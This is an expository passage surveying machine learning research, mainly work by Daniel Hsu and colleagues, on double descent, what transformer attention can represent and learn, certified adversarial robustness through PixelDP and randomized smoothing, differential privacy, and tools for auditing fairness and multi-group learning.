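*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traced the curve back to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found the peak by varying the number of examples instead of the number of features. Opper and colleagues proved a version in 1990, and Robert Duin showed similar curves on real data in 2000. The double descent paper had suggested that the effect "may have been historically overlooked", and Belkin and colleagues credit the earlier work in the final version of the Gaussian paper. Loog and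 colleagues accept that the results on neural networks and random forests go well beyond this earlier work.

Researchers also disagree about what the horizontal axis should measure. In the random forest experiments, Belkin and colleagues used what they call a "hybrid" measure of capacity, first letting trees grow until they fitted the data, then averaging more and more full-sized trees. More leaves make a tree more flexible, but averaging makes the predictions smoother, so the curve turns down where they switch from growing trees to averaging them. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) calls for rethinking parameter counting. The same objection applies to linear regression. Up to p = n, each new feature lets the model fit more of the data, but after that it only widens the choice of exact fits. If complexity is measured by the norm of the fitted model, it falls after the peak, and the second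 descent is a return to simpler models.

This account of what the curve means seems right, and it agrees with the small-norm explanation. The practical finding still holds, because an engineer chooses a network's width and not its norm. The neural network experiment varied only the width, except that networks below the peak started from the weights of a smaller network and those above it started from random weights. When every network started from random weights, the results were noisier but the peak was still there.

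Regularization, which discourages complicated fits, is a more serious limit on the claim. Hastie and colleagues showed that in linear regression the double descent shape disappears with the best choice of ridge penalty, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients. Stopping training early can also hide the peak, and the double descent paper gives this as one reason few people had noticed it. Because good regularization can remove the peak, it is better understood as a risk of fitting without regularization than as a law about model size.

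*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) argues that double descent studies should measure bias and variance separately, because they plot only the risk, which can fall while variance is still rising. The Gaussian formula partly addresses this objection by showing that the variance from label noise falls above the peak. Label noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1) to the risk there, and in the example this term drops from 40σ² at 42 features to 0.68σ² at 100.

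Recent critics argue that older ideas already explain double descent. *Double Descent* (2024) attributes it in linear models to underfitting, because the risk falls again when larger models include the features that describe the true relationship. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that linear models show double descent too, and that PAC-Bayes bounds can track it. These bounds limit the risk using the training error and how far the fitted model departs from a preference set in advance. Larger models can do better under these bounds because they are more compressible. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) treats the Gaussian case as a well-known theorem and adds that such features often have little practical use.

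Much of this is compatible with Hsu's work. The Gaussian formula treats unused signal as noise, and small norm and compressibility are both forms of simplicity. The disagreement is over how much new theory was necessary. The 2018 interpolation paper argued that existing bounds could not explain why models that exactly fit noisy data can predict well. That criticism was fair for bounds that depend on the flexibility of a whole class of models, but it is less convincing for bounds that depend on the particular model that training finds.

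### What one layer of attention can do

A transformer turns each item in a sequence, such as a word, into a query, a key and a value, all short lists of numbers. An attention unit, or head, scores every pair of positions by multiplying the query at one by the key at the other. It converts the scores into weights and, for each position, outputs a weighted average of the values. The length of the queries and keys is the embedding dimension, m. A layer runs several heads in parallel, and a transformer stacks many layers.

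Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, looked for tasks that suit this design. In sparse averaging, each of N positions has a vector and a list of q positions, and the task is to output the average of the vectors at the listed positions. One attention unit can approximate this with m of about q log N. A recurrent network, which reads the sequence in order and carries a memory forward, needs a memory that grows in proportion to N, because any earlier vector might be on a later list. The first layer of an ordinary fully connected network must also grow in width in proportion to N.

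They also proved that m cannot be much smaller than q. The proof uses a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a subset of q objects and want to know whether the subsets overlap. A classic result is that they must exchange at least q bits in the worst case. Alice can encode her subset as the list at one position, and Bob can encode his in the vectors. If an attention unit could average the right vectors, Alice would only have to send Bob one query for him to work out the answer. The query must therefore contain on the order of q bits.

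A single layer can find matching pairs more easily than matching triples. Suppose the task is to mark each whole number in a sequence that adds up with another to a multiple of 100, as 37 does with 63. One unit with m = 3 can do this for a sequence of any length. It places the numbers on a circle so that the score for x and y depends on cos(2π(x + y)/100), which is highest exactly when they match. If three numbers must add up to a multiple of 100, like 20, 30 and 50, Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer can do the task only if its size (heads × embedding dimension × bits of precision) grows almost in proportion to N.

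Sanford and colleagues only conjecture a similar limit for transformers with more layers. Two layers can easily handle the inputs in their proof, so extending it would take a different argument. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) omits this qualification when it reports that self-attention cannot handle triples efficiently. The task is much easier with hints. If two of the three numbers are always adjacent, for example, one layer can add up neighbours and the next can match pairs. A special kind of attention that scores triples directly needs only one unit, but for 1,000 items it must score a billion ordered triples, compared with a million pairs for ordinary attention. Sanford and colleagues doubt that language often requires this kind of attention, since a subject, verb and object tend to be close together.

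### Following sixteen links

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned to tasks with many steps. Their k-hop task is to start at the last item in a sequence, find its previous occurrence, move to the item just after that, and do this k times in total. In the sequence b c a b d a, the last item is a, and the earlier a is followed by b. The earlier b is followed by c, so the answer for k = 2 is c.

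A transformer can follow 16 links in six layers because it works on every position at once. In the first two layers, each position finds its own next link. In the third, each position copies the link from the position it points to, so it then points two links ahead. The next three layers extend this to four, eight and sixteen links. In general, a transformer can follow k links in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with a single head and an embedding dimension that does not grow with N.

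Networks trained on sequences of 100 letters matched this pattern. Those with four layers did well up to k = 4, those with five up to k = 8, and those with six up to k = 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the steps of the construction.

The trick reflects a general link between transformers and massively parallel computation, in which many machines with small memories alternate between local work and exchanging messages. One attention layer can deliver a round of messages. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any R-round procedure if each machine's memory is small enough. Conversely, such machines can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L, though this may take about N² machines.

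The six-layer construction for k = 16 is proved, but the claim that depth must grow like log k depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. This widely believed conjecture states that machines of this kind need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. Even if the conjecture is true, the claim only describes growth as k and N increase together and the network stays fairly narrow. It does not prove that 16 links need six layers, for which the evidence is experimental.

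The limits on rival designs do not depend on a conjecture. A recurrent network, including newer forms such as Mamba, needs either at least k layers or a width on the order of N/k⁶. Similar limits apply to some faster approximations of attention. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps must write at least k of them or be similarly large. But 16⁶ is about 17 million, so for k = 16 these bounds are weak unless the sequence is far longer than that.

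### What training finds

Most of these results are about what a network could compute with the right weights, and they allow arbitrarily complicated calculations at each position. Two papers from 2025 show how much still depends on training.

Standard attention is slow because it scores all N² pairs. *Fast attention mechanisms*, a 2025 paper by Hsu's group (Liu, Yu and colleagues), uses hashing to put similar queries and keys into the same buckets and averages only the values in matching buckets. The running time can then grow only a little faster than N. The group proved that this version can still match pairs with one unit and follow k links with depth of order log k. Simulating it takes close to N machines instead of N², so it also corresponds more closely to parallel computation.

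Gradient descent cannot train hashing, so they trained ordinary attention and converted the result. The converted network made no errors when matching pairs among 32 numbers. When following a single link through 100 letters, a two-layer network had an error rate of about 10% at best, although the theory guarantees that a large enough network of this type can do the task perfectly.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, including Hsu, 2025) proved that learning a solution can be much harder than representing it. The task combines facts in the input with facts the network must already have learned. For example, if John is a quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, working out when he plays also requires knowing that quarterbacks play football. The task alternates k lookups given in the input with k hidden ones, each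 a rearrangement of N items. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution, so five layers are enough for k = 16.

About kN log N full-length examples contain enough information to learn the task, but Wang and colleagues proved that statistical-query methods cannot learn it efficiently from such examples alone. These methods learn from approximate averages over the data, much as gradient descent does, and they need either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. This is because partial solutions are uncorrelated with the final answer, so training provides no signal that a half-right network is making progress.

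Easier examples provide that sign. If training starts with one pair of lookups and moves on to two, four, eight and sixteen, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially, with a bound of about k⁴N⁶. Mixing all the lengths from the start also works, because each layer gets almost no useful signal until the layer below has learned its part. In an experiment with five items, a five-layer network learned the 16-fold task perfectly, though the researchers had fixed some of its weights to suit the known solution. A more standard transformer learned the four-fold task from a mixture of lengths but failed when it saw only four-fold examples. The six-layer networks that followed 16 links in the 2024 experiments had also trained on a mixture, with every k from 0 to 16.

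## Guarantees of robustness, privacy and fairness

A neural network that predicts well on average can still fail on an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. A small sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software classify the sign as a yield sign. By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences, and attackers had broken most of them, sometimes within months. Hsu and his Columbia colleagues Geambasu and Jana wanted a defence that provably works against every attack up to a given size.

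They mostly measured the size of a change to an image by its 2-norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could take one value from 0 to 1 or shift 100 values by 0.1 each.

### An image as a database

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, which appeared at a security conference in 2019, borrowed a tool from another field. Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a database. It requires an algorithm to behave randomly enough that its output reveals little about any one record. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

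P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 1.1.

A robustness guarantee can take the same form as differential privacy. PixelDP, a method by Lecuyer and colleagues, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records, and measures the difference between two images by a norm instead of counting changed records. If the classifier's scores are differentially private in this sense, a small change to the image can alter their distribution only slightly. PixelDP does not protect the privacy of the people in the training photographs.

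Suppose the network gives each label a random score between 0 and 1, and the prediction is the label with the highest average score. The average of such a score is the area under the curve of P(score > t) as t goes from 0 to 1. Differential privacy limits each of these probabilities, so it also limits the area. For any label, and any altered image x′ within the permitted distance of x,

E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(A(x) > t) dt ≤ e^ε E[A(x′)] + δ.

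The same bound holds with x and x′ swapped. An attack can therefore push the top label's average score s₁ no lower than (s₁ − δ)/e^ε, and raise the runner-up's score s₂ no higher than e^ε s₂ + δ. The top label is certain to stay on top if

s₁ > e^(2ε) s₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the top score is 0.80 and the runner-up has 0.08, the threshold is about 0.777 and the prediction passes. In the worst case the top score falls to 0.276 and the runner-up's rises to 0.267. If the runner-up has 0.10 instead, the threshold is about 0.925 and the prediction fails. The bound then cannot rule out a successful attack, though one may not exist.

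Here δ adds no risk that the guarantee fails, though privacy researchers often think of it as the chance of failure. Scores never exceed 1, so a rare large change can move an average by at most δ, and the test already allows for that.

### Noise, repeated draws and the autoencoder

PixelDP makes the scores private by adding random noise at one layer of the network. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of

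σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × ΔL/ε,

where L is the size of attack to defend against and Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that the layers before the noise can magnify a change. With Δ = 1 and L = 0.1, σ is about 0.25.

Any calculation on a differentially private output is also differentially private, so one noisy layer is enough, however complicated the rest of the network is. Lecuyer and colleagues recommended adding the noise early, where sensitivity is easy to calculate. Ordinary training would then make the layers before the noise amplify their signal until the noise no longer mattered, so the researchers kept the sensitivity of those layers, Δ, at or below 1 throughout training.

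Nobody can calculate the average scores of a large network exactly, so PixelDP estimates them by running the network repeatedly with fresh noise. The certificate must allow for the error in these estimates, and it still has a small chance of being wrong, which more runs can reduce. Predictions that barely qualify need many runs. For example, the prediction with scores of 0.80 and 0.08 would pass only if both estimates were accurate to within about 0.003.

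Retraining a large network with noise on a dataset as big as ImageNet would have taken a lot of computation. Lecuyer and colleagues instead added the noise inside an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input. After training the autoencoder, they placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing Google network, and trained the two together briefly. The guarantee then applied to Inception's predictions, with no change to Inception's design.

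### What PixelDP could certify

The version built for attacks of size 0.1 reduced Inception's accuracy on unaltered images from 77.5% to 68.3%. For 59% of test images, its prediction was correct and certified against 2-norm changes smaller than 0.09. Such a change could shift one colour value by about 23 of its 255 levels, or 100 values by about two levels each. With more noise, the method certified 40% of images against changes up to size 0.2, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 57.7%.

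These were the first such guarantees for a network and dataset of this size. They are lower bounds, and the network did much better than they guaranteed against the strongest attack the researchers tried. Against attacks of size 0.5, well beyond the certified range, it stayed above 60% accuracy while the undefended network fell to 11%.

Certifying a prediction typically took about 300 runs and 42 times the usual computation. Choosing a label without certifying it took 25 runs and about three times the usual computation.

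PixelDP protected weakly against attacks that change every pixel a little. The ∞-norm measures such attacks by the largest change to any one value. Shifting every colour value in an image of Inception's input size by a single level, which nobody would notice, gives a 2-norm of about 2. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, PixelDP's accuracy fell to zero when an attack could change each value by 0.06. A rival network trained against such attacks was still 22% accurate, but it offered no guarantee.

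### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, credited PixelDP with proposing the method but dropped the name, because their improved analysis no longer used differential privacy. They add Gaussian noise to the image itself and predict the label that the classifier gives most often. If the top label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change smaller than

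R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve.

The new formula certifies a much larger radius. When σ is again 0.25 and the top two labels have probabilities 0.80 and 0.08, PixelDP certifies a radius of about 0.1, while the new formula gives 0.28. If the second label's probability is 0.10 instead, PixelDP cannot certify a radius of 0.1, but the new formula still gives about 0.27.

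Among all classifiers with the same probabilities, the proof finds the one that a given change would hurt most. With two labels, its boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the change. Because such a classifier is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compared PixelDP with smoothing on the same small transformer. Both had an accuracy of about 81% on CIFAR-10, but smoothing certified 75.75% of images at radius 0.05, while PixelDP certified 51.65%. PixelDP's lasting contribution is therefore its method of adding noise and averaging, more than its original bound.

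### Recent results on ImageNet

Most of the recent gains come from better classifiers of noisy images. A common approach removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying, much as PixelDP put an autoencoder in front of the Inception classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the cases where the denoiser's mistakes were most confusing. They certified 74% of images at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1, among the highest figures reported in 2025 and 2026. But they tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

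*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trained one network to do both jobs and reached 64.0% and 51.2% on 500 images, taking under two minutes per image. DensePure, a 2022 method that denoises in many steps and takes votes, scores 67.0% at radius 1 in the comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). In the 2025 paper's test, which used a smaller budget and a different classifier, DensePure scored 38.4% and took 52 minutes per image. These differences make it hard to name a single best method.

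The amount of noise is also a compromise, because small radii call for little noise and large radii for a lot. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used a second smoothed network to set the noise level for each image, and certified that nearby images would get the same level. They reached 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to differential privacy, using it to analyse a guided diffusion denoiser.

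Smoothing still takes a lot of computation, typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replaced most of these runs with a calculation that treats the network as roughly linear near the image, so the certificate depends on how accurate that approximation is. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided sampling by using a network whose output cannot change by more than its input does, so its certificates carry no risk of sampling error. They scaled the design to more than a billion parameters.

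### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will not change, not that it is correct. If 90% of a clinic's patients were healthy, a model that called every patient healthy would be perfectly robust and have a certified accuracy of 90% at every radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

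The guarantee also covers only changes below the stated size. Rotating a photograph slightly can change its pixel values greatly. A sticker that turns 100 values from black to white makes a change with a 2-norm of 10, while Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 29% of images at radius 3. These methods can therefore prove little about the stop sign example often used to introduce this subject.

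Certified accuracy is also an average over test images, so it may not hold for images from another source. The certificate does not protect against tampering with the training data. An attacker who can submit the same image many times has more chances to benefit from a sampling error.

### Private learning

Hsu had worked on differential privacy for its usual purpose, protecting the privacy of data, well before PixelDP. Hsu's CV lists three papers with Kamalika Chaudhuri, on private learning (2011), private statistical estimation (2012) and privately choosing the best of many options (2014, also with Shuang Song).

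*Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning* (2011) is about how many examples a private algorithm needs. Without privacy, the clinic needed only 59 correct diagnoses to learn a good cutoff. Chaudhuri and Hsu proved that if readings can take any value on a continuous scale, no finite number of diagnoses is enough for a private algorithm with δ = 0 to learn a good cutoff for every population.

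A simplified argument shows why. Suppose all the readings fall in a narrow band with the true cutoff in the middle. A learned cutoff outside the band would misclassify half the patients, so assume a useful algorithm must output a cutoff inside it at least half the time. Now consider K separate bands where the readings could fall. Replacing all n records turns the data for one band into the data for another, and each replacement changes the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. So on any one dataset, the algorithm must output a cutoff in each of the K bands with probability at least ½e^(−εn). These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so n must be at least ln(K/2)/ε. A continuous scale has room for any number of bands, so the required n has no upper limit.

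The paper offers two solutions. The clinic can use prior knowledge of where readings tend to fall, or it can keep only the diagnoses private.

Hsu built Sage with Lecuyer, Geambasu and others in 2019. Every model trained on the same data reveals a little more about it, so a company that keeps training models eventually uses up its privacy budget, the total privacy loss it is willing to allow. Sage divides incoming data into blocks, for example by day, and gives each block its own budget. If the budget is 1 and each model uses 0.1, a block can be used for ten models before Sage retires it. New blocks keep arriving, so training can continue indefinitely while the loss for any one record stays within the limit. A person who adds a record every day has weaker protection, because losses from different blocks add up. Sage also retrains a model with more data or more of the budget until it passes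 a quality test.

### Detecting targeting and unfair treatment

Sunlight (2015), another project with Lecuyer and Geambasu, tested which pieces of personal information cause a person to see a particular advertisement. The researchers set up many accounts, gave each a random selection of inputs such as emails on different topics, and recorded the advertisements that appeared. They used part of the data to guess which inputs an advertisement targeted and the rest to test the guess. They also corrected for the number of tests, since testing 1,000 untargeted advertisements at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms. They found evidence against two statements by Google that it did not target advertisements on certain sensitive or prohibited topics.

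FairTest, which Hsu developed with Florian Tramèr, Atlidakis, Geambasu and others, applies similar statistics to a company's own software. It looks for links between a program's results, such as prices or errors, and attributes such as race or age. An overall average can hide a problem in one group, so FairTest searches for the subgroups where the link is strongest and checks them on separate data. Developers can also enter a legitimate explanation and see whether the link remains after accounting for it. In one test, FairTest found that a program for predicting patients' health made larger errors for older people.

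A program that passes such a test may become unfair when its users change. Suppose a lender approves half of men and half of women, but most of the approved women live in one city. If fewer applications later come from that city, the two approval rates will drift apart. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020), by Debmalya Mandal, Samuel Deng, Jana, Jeannette Wing and Hsu, presents a method for training a classifier to stay fair when the training examples are given different weights. The method repeatedly finds the weights under which the classifier performs worst and improves the classifier in response. In experiments, the resulting classifiers stayed fair under a wider range of changes than those trained with earlier methods, with some loss of accuracy. The guarantee covers only reweightings of the people already in the data, so it does not apply to groups that the data left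 out.

### Multi-group learning

Equal treatment is not always the goal. A hospital may care more that its model is accurate for every kind of patient, including older women or people with diabetes. Multi-group learning aims for one predictor f that does nearly as well on each group g as the best simple rule h for that group:

risk of f on g ≤ lowest risk of any h on g + ε.

Training a separate model for each group fails when groups overlap, because several models would apply to an older woman with diabetes, with no way to choose between them.

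Tosh and Hsu (2022), in *Simple and Near-Optimal Algorithms for Hidden Stratification and Multi-Group Learning*, gave a simple algorithm that starts with one prediction rule for everyone. If another rule would do clearly better on some group, the algorithm adds an instruction to the top of a list to use that rule for that group. It repeats this until no other rule would do much better on any group. To make a prediction, it uses the first instruction on the list that applies to the person.

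A new instruction may make predictions worse for an overlapping group, but the process must end. Each instruction changes predictions only within its own group, so lowering that group's risk also lowers the risk for the whole population. If every group includes at least 10% of patients and each instruction lowers its group's risk by at least five percentage points, the overall risk falls by at least half a point each time, so the list can have at most 200 instructions. Tosh and Hsu also gave a more complicated algorithm that needs close to the smallest possible number of examples.

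*Group-Realizable Multi-Group Learning by Minimizing Empirical Risk* (2026), by Navid Ardeshir, Deng, Hsu and Jingwen Liu, shows that fewer examples are enough when each group has a simple rule that is perfect for it, even if no single rule is perfect for everyone. Ordinary learning also needs fewer examples when a perfect rule exists.
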